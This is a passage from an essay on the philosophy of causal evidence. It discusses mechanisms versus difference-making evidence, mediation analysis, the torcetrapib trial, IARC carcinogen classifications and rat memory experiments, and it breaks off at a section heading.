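Claveau's real example is employment protection, the laws that make it difficult to dismiss workers. Studies of individual firms and workers find that firms subject to stricter rules dismiss fewer people but are also less willing to hire, so the unemployed take longer to find work. With invented numbers, the share of workers who lose their jobs each month might fall from 5 to 4 per cent while the average search lengthens from 1 month to 1.25, which leaves the unemployment rate at 5 per cent (4 × 1.25). Comparisons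 between countries rarely find a statistically significant effect of employment protection on unemployment. These comparisons are imprecise, so on their own they would be weak evidence that the effect is zero, but together with the studies of firms and workers they have persuaded most economists in the field that it is.

In the other invented case, nothing cancels out. Suppose a drug lowers high cholesterol to normal in half of a population and doesn't change it in the other half. Suppose normal cholesterol prevents heart attacks only in the second half, because cholesterol doesn't harm the arteries of the first. One trial finds that the drug normalises cholesterol in 50 per cent of people. In another trial, researchers normalise everybody's cholesterol by other means and find that this prevents heart attacks in 50 per cent of them. A researcher might multiply the two results and expect the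 drug to prevent heart attacks in 25 per cent of people, but it prevents none.

Multiplying would be correct if the people who respond at one link were no more or less likely than others to respond at the next. Without that assumption, the trials only put bounds on the share of people in whom A changes B. Let p be the share in whom A changes D, and q the share in whom that change in D would change B. If A affects B only through D, the share in whom A changes B is the overlap between the two groups, which is at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. With p and q both 0.5, the drug could work in anywhere from none to half of the population. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, it must work in at least 70 per cent.

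Cases like these are why Shan and Williamson ask about counteracting mechanisms and about how many individuals a mechanism operates in. In both cases, a trial of A and B would show whether A changes B, even if nobody knew about the paths or the groups. Researchers could also work out the answer from the links alone if they knew every path, or if they could test both links within each half of the population. So neither case refutes the view that mechanisms are chains of difference-making. Complete knowledge of the links in every individual would settle whether A changes B, but researchers hardly ever have it.

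### What a known effect leaves open

The inference also fails in the opposite direction, where even perfect knowledge would not help. Suppose a very large trial has shown that raising A by one unit raises B by 0.4. The following models all fit this result.

| Model | Effect of A on D | Effect of D on B | Effect by another path | Total effect of A on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D carries the whole effect | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
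| D is a by-product of A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A does not affect D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Measuring D in the trial would rule out the last model but not the by-product model, in which A raises both D and B, so D and B are associated although neither causes the other. An experiment that changed D while holding A fixed would distinguish the first two models, because B would change in only one of them. This is again difference-making evidence, but it is about whether D affects B, which the result for A and B doesn't show.

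The difference between such models matters when someone wants to use the result elsewhere. Marchionni and Reijula discuss a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught pregnant women how to feed their children better and reduced malnutrition. A similar programme failed in Bangladesh. In Tamil Nadu, mothers decided what their children ate, but in Bangladesh mothers-in-law often did, and the programme didn't teach them. The Tamil Nadu result was correct for that state, but it didn't show that the effect depended on an intermediate step, the mother's control over the food.

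Marchionni and Reijula make a similar point about pension defaults. If people stay with the default because choosing takes effort while they are unsure what they want, they may change their minds after living with lower take-home pay for a while, and the policy would become less effective. If they stay because they take the default as a recommendation, there is no particular reason to expect this decline, even though the initial effect could be the same.

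Evidence about both the total effect and the links can still mislead. The philosopher Julian Reiss imagines that researchers find a correlation between watching violent television and behaving violently, and a psychological mechanism by which such programmes make some viewers more aggressive. But the programmes deter others from violence, and the two mechanisms cancel exactly. Watching violent television therefore does not cause violence overall, and the correlation comes from a confounder, socio-economic status.

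Shan and Williamson reply that these researchers haven't met the standard, since they should have held socio-economic status fixed and looked for a deterrent effect. They add that a large correlation makes such errors less likely, because a confounder or counteracting mechanism strong enough to matter would probably already be known. This reply is sensible, but it relies on researchers having thought of the right confounders and paths. Shan and Williamson accept this, saying that establishing a causal claim is fallible and that a method can be the best available even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

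### Where the demand for mechanisms stops

The thesis faces a regress if every link of a mechanism needs a mechanism of its own. To show that A causes B through D, researchers must establish that A causes D and that D causes B. If each of those claims needs an intermediate step, there are four claims to establish, then eight, and 1,024 after ten rounds, so researchers could never establish any causal claim.

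Shan and Williamson ask only that some mechanism exist. They also let researchers rely on an established claim without reassessing the studies behind it, unless new studies overturn the claim. For example, someone testing a new statin can assume that the liver uses a certain enzyme to make cholesterol.

Even researchers with unlimited time would have to stop asking for mechanisms at some point. Psillos and Ioannidis argue in *Mechanisms, counterfactuals and laws* that all mechanisms depend on laws or counterfactuals, but that some laws and counterfactuals are primitive facts with no underlying mechanism. If two electrons repel each other and no smaller parts make them do so, it is a mistake to ask for the mechanism of the repulsion. The word "normally" in the Russo-Williamson thesis would have to cover such cases.

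So the regress does not refute the thesis, but the way it ends favours the critics. It can end with a link that researchers established by changing one thing and observing another, without knowing any mechanism for that link. It is much harder to find a mechanism whose links researchers established without any evidence of what changes what. Defenders of production would have to say that people sometimes simply see an activity, as when a microscope video shows an immune cell engulfing yeast.

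### Ordinary variety of evidence

Claveau thinks scientists collect both kinds of evidence for the same reason they repeat a measurement with a different instrument. When methods that can go wrong for different reasons agree, their result is unlikely to be mistaken. He calls such methods *error independent*.

His case is the effect of unemployment benefits on unemployment. Comparisons between countries almost always find that countries with higher benefits have more unemployment. But the causation could run the other way, because governments may raise benefits in response to public pressure when unemployment is high. Studies of individual job seekers aren't open to that objection, and most find that people with higher benefits stay unemployed longer. But those studies may miss other ways benefits affect unemployment. People who don't qualify for benefits may look harder for a job when benefits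 are generous, because having worked would entitle them to benefits in future. The effect of a reform on a few people may also differ from its effect on a whole country, since job seekers compete for vacancies. Both kinds of study suggest that benefits raise unemployment, although the studies of individuals typically suggest a smaller effect.

Agreement between only two methods is modest evidence. Claveau points out that if both methods were no more reliable than coin tosses, they would still agree half the time, and their agreement would not be evidence for their conclusion.

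Shan and Williamson say that Evidential Pluralism is more specific than the advice to use varied methods, because it identifies which studies are relevant and why. The case of the divided population supports them. Twenty studies could show by twenty different methods that the drug lowers cholesterol, and twenty more that lower cholesterol prevents heart attacks. Despite this variety, all forty studies would share a blind spot, since none measured the drug and heart attacks together. Claveau can accept this, because methods with a shared blind spot aren't error independent. Both explanations then support doing much the same research. The two sides still disagree about whether evidence of a correlation is normally *required*.

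Claveau thinks that a causal claim can be established without evidence of correlation. He argues that economists have established that stricter conditions for receiving unemployment benefits, such as having to prove that one is looking for work, reduce unemployment. They had no measure of strictness that was comparable between countries, so nobody could correlate strictness with unemployment across countries. They relied instead on models and on studies of individual job seekers. Shan and Williamson reply that there was evidence of correlation within particular countries, such as the Netherlands and Switzerland, and that economists have not established the claim for countries in general.

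Part of this disagreement is about the word "establish". Claveau counts a claim as established if the relevant scientific community accepts it, whereas Shan and Williamson require a substantial body of evidence that meets their standard. Economists could have accepted the claim without being entitled to. But if Shan and Williamson count any claim without a correlation as not yet established, no example from the history of science can show that they are wrong about what establishing a claim requires. They would then need to defend the requirement by showing that it prevents errors, as it does in the two invented cases.

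### When a mechanism is enough

Dragulinescu accepts that difference-making is an essential part of a mechanism, but uses this to defend the Russo-Williamson thesis. Clarke and colleagues had suggested grading evidence of a mechanism by how many independent methods and research groups confirm its features, what proportion of the features they have found, whether similar mechanisms are known, and whether the mechanism is robust, meaning reproducible across a wide range of conditions. Dragulinescu argues that a mechanism is robust if it keeps making the same difference when conditions vary. To grade the evidence for the step from statins to lower cholesterol, one would ask whether changing the dose changes cholesterol, and whether it still does so in older patients, in people with diabetes, or alongside other drugs.

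This makes the grading much clearer, but it grades each mechanism by its own effect. A very robust mechanism could still be cancelled by another robust mechanism, as the two paths in the linear model cancel each other. Dragulinescu recognises this problem and concludes that evidence of mechanisms nearly always needs to be weighed together with studies of whole populations. He also thinks that mechanisms involve more than difference-making, such as how their parts are arranged in space and time. So a supporter of the thesis can accept much of the reductive argument that Marchionni and Reijula use to reject the idea of two kinds of evidence.

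Dragulinescu allows that in extremely rare cases, knowledge of a mechanism is enough to establish a causal claim. One possible example, which he takes from Howick, is radiotherapy for a large goitre (a swollen thyroid gland) that is causing an obstruction. He thinks such cases are possible only because a mechanism already includes difference-making, since otherwise we could never learn from the mechanism that the treatment makes a difference.

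Parachutes, which need no randomised trial, are the clearest case. Shan and Williamson say that features of the parachute mechanism confirm that using a parachute is negatively correlated with injury in falls from a great height. They infer the correlation from the mechanism, rather than the other way round. A person in free fall reaches about 55 metres per second, while a person under an open parachute lands at about 5. Since kinetic energy increases with the square of speed, a person without a parachute has to lose about 120 times as much energy on hitting the ground.

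The parachute case includes some evidence about the total effect, since people know what usually happens to those who fall from a great height without a parachute. But most of the support comes from the mechanism, which avoids the problems in the two invented cases. Air resistance slows every falling body, so an open parachute slows the landing for nearly everyone, and hitting the ground at 55 metres per second kills almost everybody. Both links must therefore hold together in most people. Parachutes can also do harm, for instance when their lines tangle, but not enough to cancel out a benefit of this size. Drugs rarely meet these conditions. A drug travels in the blood to organs other than its target, patients respond to it differently, and its benefit is often small enough for an unnoticed side effect to outweigh it.

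## Trials and cohort studies that measure intermediate steps

The side effects of the drug torcetrapib seem to have outweighed any benefit. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between the particles that carry it in the blood. Cholesterol in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles builds up in the arteries, while people with more cholesterol in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles tend to have fewer heart attacks. Blocking CETP lowers LDL cholesterol and raises HDL cholesterol, so doctors had two reasons to expect it to protect the heart.

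There was evidence for the links between blocking CETP and preventing cardiovascular disease. The review *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that blocking CETP prevented arterial disease in rabbits, and that in early studies of patients torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 60 to 100 per cent and lowered LDL cholesterol by up to 20 per cent. *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib through Lipid-modification (REVEAL)*, the planning paper for a later trial, summarises large trials of other treatments in which lowering LDL cholesterol by about 40 milligrams per decilitre for four to five years reduced coronary events and strokes by about a fifth. The evidence that HDL cholesterol protects people was mostly observational.

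The LDL link alone gives a rough prediction for the main trial of torcetrapib. According to NEJM Clinician, all the patients started with less than 100 milligrams of LDL cholesterol per decilitre, so lowering it by a quarter removes at most 25 milligrams. If a reduction of 40 milligrams prevents a fifth of events, a reduction of 25 prevents about 13 per cent of them (0.8^(25/40) ≈ 0.87), even if the extra HDL cholesterol does nothing.

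### One trial in both roles

In the ILLUMINATE trial, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007, *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*) randomly assigned 15,067 patients to take either torcetrapib with a statin or the statin alone. After a year, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72.1 per cent and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9 per cent. But the patients on torcetrapib had more heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events, with a hazard ratio of 1.25 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). At any given time, among patients who had not yet had an event, those taking torcetrapib were having one at a rate about 25 per cent higher. The hazard ratio for death from any cause was 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19).

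The trial ended early, on 2 December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports absolute increases of 1.2 percentage points in cardiovascular events and 0.4 in deaths. With about 7,500 patients in each group, that is roughly 90 extra events and 30 extra deaths.

ILLUMINATE was both an association study and a mechanistic study of torcetrapib and heart disease, because the researchers recorded cardiovascular events as well as cholesterol, through which the drug was supposed to work. Torcetrapib would have looked like a great success if they had measured only cholesterol. Without the cholesterol measurements, someone could have blamed the trial's result on a dose too low to affect cholesterol. Together, the measurements show that the drug changed cholesterol as its designers intended and that patients taking it did worse anyway.

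This leaves open why patients given torcetrapib did worse. Barter and colleagues also found that the drug raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 millimetres of mercury, lowered potassium in the blood, and raised sodium, bicarbonate and aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. These are signs of an off-target effect, meaning something the drug does other than block CETP. But Barter and colleagues could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful, and they described the extra deaths and illness as being of "unknown mechanism". Explaining the harm would have required working out how much came from blocking CETP and how much from the off-target effect.

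### Direct and indirect effects

*Mediation analysis* is a set of statistical methods for dividing the effect of A on B into a part that goes through D and a part that does not. Write B(a, d) for the average risk of a heart attack if we set A to a and D to d, and D(a) for the level D would reach if we set A to a. A is 1 for patients who take the drug and 0 for those who do not. Then

total effect = B(1, D(1)) − B(0, D(0))

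direct effect = B(1, D(0)) − B(0, D(0))

indirect effect = B(1, D(1)) − B(1, D(0)).

The direct effect is what the drug would do if everyone's HDL cholesterol stayed where it would have been without the drug. The indirect effect is what the change in HDL cholesterol adds for people taking the drug. The two add up to the total effect because the term B(1, D(0)) cancels.

The difficulty is that nobody can observe B(1, D(0)). It describes patients who take the drug but have the HDL cholesterol they would have had without it. Analysts estimate it from other patients. In the simplest version, they

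1. compare B between the two groups to get the total effect,
2. compare D between the two groups to get the effect of A on D,
3. compare B between patients with different levels of D *within* each group to get the effect of D on B,
4. multiply the results of steps 2 and 3 to get the indirect effect, and subtract it from the total effect to get the direct effect.

Random assignment makes the comparisons in steps 1 and 2 fair, but not the comparison in step 3, because nobody assigned patients to a level of HDL cholesterol. Patients with high HDL cholesterol may differ in other ways from patients with low levels.

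Suppose that neither a drug nor HDL cholesterol affects heart attacks by any route. Each group in a trial has 1,000 patients, 500 robust and 500 frail. Robust patients have a 10 per cent risk of a heart attack and frail patients have a 30 per cent risk, whatever they take. Robust patients are more likely to have high HDL cholesterol, and the drug raises it in both kinds of patient.

| Patients | Robust | Frail | Heart attacks | Risk |
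|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug, low HDL | 250 | 450 | 160 | 22.9% |
| No drug, high HDL | 250 | 50 | 40 | 13.3% |
| Drug, low HDL | 50 | 250 | 80 | 26.7% |
| Drug, high HDL | 450 | 250 | 120 | 17.1% |

Each group has 200 heart attacks, so the estimated total effect is zero, which is correct. The estimate that the drug raises the share of patients with high HDL cholesterol from 30 to 70 per cent is also correct. But within each group, patients with high HDL cholesterol have a heart attack risk 9.5 percentage points lower than the others. The estimated indirect effect is therefore 0.4 × (−9.5) = −3.8 points, and the estimated direct effect is 0 − (−3.8) = +3.8 points.

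An analyst would conclude that, for every hundred patients, the drug prevents nearly four heart attacks by raising HDL cholesterol and causes nearly four through some harmful side effect. Both conclusions are false. A company that believed them might spend years looking for a drug that raised HDL cholesterol without the side effect, but that drug would not prevent heart attacks.

The mistake comes from comparing patients who have the same HDL cholesterol for different reasons. Only 17 per cent of patients with high HDL cholesterol who aren't on the drug are frail. In the drug group the figure is 36 per cent, because many of these patients have high HDL cholesterol as a result of the drug. An analyst who had recorded frailty could compare only robust patients and would find a 10 per cent risk in every group. But that only works for confounders that someone has thought of and measured.

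Mediation analysis also assumes that A doesn't affect the confounders between D and B. This assumption might fail for torcetrapib. Suppose aldosterone damages the heart and also lowers potassium. Potassium and deaths would then be associated even if the loss of potassium were harmless. Adjusting for aldosterone would remove this confounding, but because the drug changes aldosterone, estimating how much of the harm goes through potassium would still take further assumptions. Even without confounding, multiplying in step 4 can give the wrong answer if the people whose D responds to the drug are unusual in how their B responds to D. This was the case in the invented population where a drug normalised cholesterol only in people whom cholesterol didn't harm.

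### Looking for the cause of the extra deaths

The post hoc analyses of ILLUMINATE were largely comparisons of the kind made in step 3. Barter and colleagues found a higher risk of death among patients on torcetrapib whose potassium had fallen, or whose bicarbonate had risen, by more than the median amount. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients with a larger rise in systolic pressure had a lower death rate than patients with a smaller rise, which is surprising because raised blood pressure was also an obvious possible cause of the deaths.

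This does not rule out blood pressure as a cause. A badly weakened heart may be unable to pump hard enough to raise the pressure much, so the patients with the smallest rises may include many of the sickest. The potassium finding is open to the same kind of doubt. The trial did not randomise the size of these changes, so neither finding has the protection against confounding that randomisation gives the main result.

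*Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* also uses blood samples from the trial, which 494 participants gave at the start and again three months later. Of these, 247 later died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a hospital stay for heart failure, and the researchers matched them with 247 who had no such event. Samples like these can show which proteins torcetrapib changed. Random assignment supports that inference, but less strongly because the researchers chose participants by what later happened to them. Whether the changed proteins caused the events is again a question about D and B.

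A better way to separate the paths is to change D by other means. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events*, a 2022 review, reports that two other CETP inhibitors besides torcetrapib, dalcetrapib and evacetrapib, also failed to reduce cardiovascular disease significantly in large trials. A fourth, anacetrapib, reduced major coronary events in REVEAL, a trial that followed 30,449 people for a median of 4.1 years. The review attributes the three failures to features of the particular drugs, and anacetrapib's benefit to lower levels of apolipoprotein B, a protein carried by LDL and related particles. The planners of REVEAL also mention that niacin, which raises HDL cholesterol by 14 to 20 per cent, had no effect on cardiovascular events when added to a statin.

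These results suggest that blocking CETP isn't harmful in itself, that torcetrapib did harm in some other way, and that raising HDL cholesterol does little good. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the drugs differ in strength and the trials in length. But most of the evidence about which causal path mattered came from trials that each measured the association between one drug and later events. Together, these trials bear on torcetrapib's mechanism more directly than the potassium readings of the patients who took it.

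### Biomarkers in cohort studies

Researchers can't randomly assign people to breathe polluted air for twenty years, so they have to use cohort studies for all the steps. The *exposome* is everything a person is exposed to in a lifetime, including pollution, diet and stress outside the body and processes such as inflammation inside it. A common hypothesis is that outside exposures change the body's chemistry, and that these changes contribute to disease. *Integrating environmental mixtures in mediation analysis* makes explicit that this is a mediation model, with the outside exposure as A, a biomarker as D and the disease as B.

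Russo and Williamson (2012), in *EnviroGenomarkers*, use the project of that name to defend their thesis against philosophers who put evidence of mechanisms first, which they argue is as wrong as putting trials first. They describe the project's scientists as constantly intertwining both kinds of evidence, and they think policy needs both as well. Canali (2017), in *Methodological Novelties and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, summarises a related account by Russo and the epidemiologist Paolo Vineis. On that account, associations between markers of exposure and markers of disease are difference-making evidence and markers of the body's early responses are mechanistic evidence, so one set of blood samples can supply both.

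Canali (2019), in *Evaluating evidential pluralism in epidemiology*, tested this on another project, EXPOsOMICS, which studied air and water pollution from 2012 to 2017. He read its publications and interviewed its researchers. Many pollutants disappear from the blood quickly, but some bind to albumin, a blood protein, and stay there longer. The researchers measured these bound pollutants to find out what people had been exposed to. They also fitted statistical models of, for example, how birth weight changes with the level of a molecule in the blood, adjusting for the mother's weight and education.

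Canali doubts that this is mechanistic evidence. The measurements give a static picture of which molecules are present, and don't show what the molecules do or how they are organised. They are also open to confounding, a problem that evidence of mechanisms is supposed to help with. Canali quotes Vineis himself, writing with a colleague, on how hard it is to know whether a marker lies on the path from exposure to disease, is a side effect of the exposure or the disease, or reflects some other exposure.

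This is a good objection to treating every biomarker as evidence of a mechanism. But a static measurement of an intermediate variable is enough to make a study mechanistic in Shan and Williamson's sense. The main problem is that correlations of a molecule with pollution and with birth weight cannot show whether the molecule is an intermediate or a by-product. A study that relies on these correlations therefore gives some evidence of a mechanism, but less than its molecular detail suggests.

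Canali also argues that a dataset becomes a particular kind of evidence only when someone uses it. EXPOsOMICS participants gave their postcodes, which the researchers combined with maps of traffic and industry to estimate each person's exposure. The same cohorts supplied the blood samples and health records. *Making evidential claims in epidemiology* (Canali 2020) builds on this with the idea of "evidential claims", which researchers use to define and restrict what a dataset can be evidence for. Canali presents the view as a challenge to the Russo-Williamson thesis, but it is close to Shan and Williamson's classification by role. One difference is that Canali's classification also depends on what the researchers later do with the data.

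One of the scientists Canali interviewed gave an example of the further work needed before molecular data can be used as evidence of a mechanism. In a 2011 paper, Wang and colleagues found molecules in the blood that were correlated with cardiovascular disease. Further experiments, some on animals, traced the molecules back to a substance in meat and eggs and forward to damaged arteries. Canali says the team used the molecular data as evidence of a mechanism only after these experiments. He suggests that the thesis may hold for the health sciences as a whole rather than for each project, with epidemiology supplying the associations and other fields the mechanisms. Foreman (2024), in *Adopting mechanistic molecular biology approaches in exposome research for causal understanding*, would rather bring the laboratory work into exposome research itself.

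### How the cancer agency sorts its evidence

IARC sorts the evidence on a suspected carcinogen into three streams: studies of cancer in humans, studies of cancer in experimental animals, and mechanistic evidence. The rules are in the Preamble to its evaluations, which IARC (2019) revised to give mechanistic evidence a larger role. Human studies that include cancer as an outcome go into the human cancer stream, and studies of markers of early biological effects go into the mechanistic stream. A cohort study that finds more kidney cancer among exposed workers therefore counts as human cancer evidence, while one that finds weaker responses to vaccines among the same workers counts as mechanistic evidence.

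So the agency does not sort evidence by method. It doesn't sort strictly by object either, because knowledge of mechanisms also enters the human cancer stream. Reviewers are more confident that an association is causal if it fits what biologists know about how the substance reaches the organ. They also check that a study did not treat probable mediators as confounders, which requires some idea of the mechanism. A laboratory finding could therefore be counted twice, first by making the human studies look more convincing and again in the mechanistic stream.

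The distinction by role matches these streams best, but only roughly. The human cancer stream consists mostly of studies of the association between the substance and cancer, and much of the mechanistic stream relates the substance to something short of cancer. But the human cancer stream also includes studies of precancerous conditions and of molecular signatures in tumours. A study of the p53 mutation in the livers of people who ate aflatoxin would belong there under the 2019 rules, although it suggests a step in the mechanism. Experiments that give rats a chemical and count their tumours don't fit either role well. They measure both the substance and cancer, but in rats, so they bear on human cancer only if rats and people are similar enough.

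In the mechanistic stream, reviewers look for ten "key characteristics" that known human carcinogens often share, such as damaging genes, suppressing the immune system or causing chronic inflammation. Having one of them doesn't prove that a substance causes cancer. IARC warns, for example, that substances that don't cause cancer can also produce oxidative stress, which is on the list. Reviewers then combine the streams, and the main combinations appear in a table that IARC (2019) published with the revision.

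| Cancer in humans | Cancer in animals | Mechanistic evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | | | Group 1, carcinogenic |
| | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed humans | Group 1, carcinogenic |
| Limited | Sufficient | | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Limited | | Strong | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
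| | Sufficient | | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| | | Strong, in experimental systems | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |

"Sufficient" evidence in humans means that reviewers have found a positive association and ruled out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. If they find a credible association but cannot rule these out, the evidence is "limited".

### PFOA and later evaluations

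In November 2023 an IARC working group classified PFOA, an industrial chemical that persists in the body, as carcinogenic to humans (Group 1), although the evidence of cancer in humans was limited. Some studies had found associations with kidney and testicular cancer, but the results were inconsistent. *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (IARC, 2025) bases the classification on tumours in rats of both sexes and on strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people. In those people, PFOA alters the chemical marks that regulate genes. It also suppresses the immune system, so they have more infections and respond less well to vaccines.

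These findings relate A, exposure to PFOA, to D, a change such as weaker immunity, and the human studies among them can be confounded like any other association studies. The evidence linking D to B, cancer, comes largely from other substances, since known carcinogens often suppress the immune system. The case did not require showing that the people whose immune systems PFOA had weakened were the ones who got cancer. Its strength depends on combining studies that can go wrong in different ways. Differences in diet and occupation can confound the human studies but not the rat experiments, while results in rats may not hold in humans.

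PFOS, a related chemical that the group evaluated at the same meeting, shows how much the classification depends on the animal evidence. The mechanistic evidence was strong for PFOS too, including in exposed people, but tumours had increased only in female rats and the evidence in humans was inadequate, so the group placed PFOS in Group 2B. *Understanding IARC's PFOA and PFOS carcinogenicity assessments* (2024) argues that the working group overstated the evidence on both chemicals. It criticises the associations in human studies as weak and inconsistent, but this does little to undermine the classification of PFOA, because the working group said much the same and relied on the animal and mechanistic evidence. Its criticism of the animal studies matters more, since PFOA would not have reached Group 1 without sufficient evidence in animals.

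Later evaluations follow the same pattern. For the herbicide atrazine, IARC (2025) found limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence in experimental systems, and classified it in Group 2A. The human evidence concerned one subtype of non-Hodgkin lymphoma with a particular chromosomal rearrangement, so a molecular detail that might look mechanistic counted as part of the description of B.

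In March 2026, IARC (2026) put TCPP, an industrial chemical, in Group 2A because of tumours in animals and strong mechanistic evidence in human cells. If the mechanistic evidence had come from exposed people, TCPP would have gone into Group 1 with PFOA. Lachenmeier, Arrandale and colleagues (2026) report in *Carcinogenicity of tris(chloropropyl) phosphate, butyraldehyde, and cumyl hydroperoxide* that cumyl hydroperoxide went into Group 2B at the same meeting because of mechanistic evidence, although the evidence of cancer in humans was inadequate. Williamson (2019) writes in *Evidential Proximity, Independence, and the evaluation of carcinogenicity* that, under the procedure in use in 2018, mechanistic evidence alone could not have moved a substance out of the unclassifiable group.

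Williamson approves of giving more weight to studies of populations closer to the one of interest, but he found a problem with assessing each substance separately. The body turns styrene into styrene-7,8-oxide, and mechanistic studies indicated that if styrene causes cancer, it does so only through this oxide. The oxide must then be at least as likely to cause cancer as styrene. Yet in 2018 styrene's preliminary rating, based on human and animal studies, was "probably carcinogenic", while the oxide's was only "possibly carcinogenic", because the evidence of cancer in humans was limited for styrene but inadequate for the oxide.

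Strong mechanistic evidence about styrene oxide then raised it to the same group as styrene, so the final ratings were consistent. Williamson thinks the consistency was luck. He proposes that when one substance acts only through another, reviewers should let the evidence about the first influence their rating of the second. An association between styrene and cancer in factory workers would then count as evidence about the oxide, even though nobody had measured the oxide in those workers.

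## Laboratory experiments that disable or stimulate parts

Researchers could not stop the factory workers' bodies from turning styrene into styrene oxide to see whether fewer of them got cancer. They can do this kind of experiment on animals, and such experiments are the usual source of evidence of mechanisms. These experiments are also interventions. When researchers block a receptor in some rats but not in others and compare how the two groups behave, they are using the design of a drug trial. One possible difference is that these experiments relate a part of an animal to something the whole animal does, and many philosophers deny that a part *causes* the working of the whole it belongs to.

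### Three ways to relate a part to a whole

The philosopher Carl Craver distinguished three designs for such experiments, and researchers have used versions of all three to study how rats remember places. Rats need a brain region called the hippocampus to learn places. When researchers stimulate its cells with a brief, rapid burst of pulses, the connections between the cells, called synapses, undergo a lasting increase in strength known as *long-term potentiation* (LTP). LTP typically depends on NMDA receptors, proteins on the cells that respond to the chemical messenger glutamate. A common hypothesis is that rats remember places by strengthening synapses in this way.

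One kind of experiment disables a part and observes the effect on the whole. In 1986, Richard Morris and his colleagues gave some rats AP5, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors and prevents LTP but leaves ordinary signalling between cells intact. Oxford University Press' *Experimental Panel 16.2* (2021) describes how rats swam in a round pool clouded with powdered milk, which hid a platform under the surface. The rats could learn the platform's position from cues around the pool, but were unlikely to find it quickly by luck because it took up about 0.2 per cent of the pool's area. After 15 training sessions, the researchers removed the platform and let each rat swim for 60 seconds. The 20 control rats spent about 35 seconds in the quarter of the pool where the platform had been, compared with the 15 seconds expected by chance. The 10 rats on AP5 spent about the same time in each quarter.

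Rats that couldn't swim or see properly would also fail this test, but rats on AP5 could still learn to tell apart two differently painted platforms above the water, one steady and the other liable to tip them in. The drug also didn't make rats forget places they had learned before receiving it. The researchers had infused it into the brain's fluid-filled cavities, from which it could reach many regions. But *Synaptic plasticity and learning II* reports that infusing it into the hippocampus itself also impaired place learning, and that the impairment depended on the dose.

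These controls support the claim that NMDA receptors in the hippocampus matter for learning places. The evidence that LTP matters is weaker. In *Intracerebroventricular infusion of the NMDA receptor-associated glycine site antagonist 7-chlorokynurenate*, Bannerman, Butcher and colleagues tested a drug that acts on a different site of the receptor than AP5 does, and it made rats worse at the water maze without blocking LTP. A drug that acts on NMDA receptors can therefore impair performance in some way other than blocking LTP, and AP5 might do so too. Later researchers almost completely prevented the deficit by training rats in a different water maze before giving them AP5, so rats that already know what the task involves may be able to learn a new place without this kind of LTP.

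Another design is to stimulate a part and watch the whole. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate it with a tiny roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. A researcher could deliver a current to one of the worm's touch-sensitive neurons and see whether it backs away without being touched. The equivalent for spatial memory would be to strengthen just the right synapses in a rat's hippocampus and find that the rat swims to a place it has never visited. Researchers have also stimulated hippocampal synapses much more crudely, until they can't become any stronger. Morris (1989), in *Synaptic plasticity and learning*, cites the finding that saturating LTP in this way causes spatial amnesia. Although the researchers stimulate the hippocampus, they disable its capacity for further change.

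Researchers can also activate a whole system and observe one of its parts. Oxford University Press describes an experiment in which rats learned to avoid a dark chamber after receiving an electric shock there. This learning strengthened signals between cells in specific regions of the hippocampus. It also reduced how much LTP researchers could then produce by stimulation, which suggests that learning and stimulation strengthen synapses in the same way. Other researchers record from *place cells*, hippocampal cells that each tend to fire only when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. *Abolition of long-term stability of new hippocampal place cell maps* reports an experiment that combined such recordings with a drug that blocks NMDA receptors. In a new environment, the cells still formed maps that were stable for a short time, but the maps did not last.

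Many people call experiments that engage the whole "correlational". Craver and colleagues think this is only half true. In a memory experiment, the experimenter brings about the training and so tests whether it changes the synapses, but the experiment can't show whether that change contributes to memory. Some changes don't contribute to the activity that produces them. For example, when people perform a mental task, more blood flows to the active parts of the brain, which brain scanners detect. Craver argued that the extra blood flow is not part of the mechanism for performing the task, because people can still perform it if an experimenter prevents the increase.

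In an experiment that prevents the increase, the experimenter sets the intermediate variable, D, as well as the supposed cause, A. The torcetrapib trial ILLUMINATE did not do this. For the rats, the experimenter would train them all and then prevent the change in the synapses in half of them, chosen at random. This is a strong test of whether D is only a by-product, as long as the means of preventing D affects B only through D. The drug that Bannerman and colleagues tested shows that this condition can fail.

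### The mutual manipulability criterion

*Constitutive relevance* is the relation between a part and the working of the whole to which it contributes. A rat's hippocampus is constitutively relevant to its finding the platform, but the tips of its ears probably are not. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a criterion for establishing this relation, *mutual manipulability*. It is enough to show that

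1. the component is a part of the whole,
2. some intervention on what the component does changes what the whole does, and
3. some intervention on what the whole does changes what the component does.

If neither kind of intervention has an effect, the part is irrelevant. If only one kind has an effect, Craver and colleagues say the criterion does not settle whether the part is relevant.

Craver did not treat the relation as a kind of causation, because a cause and its effect must be distinct events, and a part is not distinct from the whole that contains it. Craver and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis, who said that his speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause his speaking the first half of it. Likewise, a nerve impulse includes its own rising phase, so it can't cause it. Causation also normally runs in only one direction, whereas on Craver's account changing either the part or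 the whole changes the other. If he is right, laboratory experiments can provide evidence of a relation that a trial of a drug's effect on heart attacks doesn't address.

### Why an intervention on the whole is never clean

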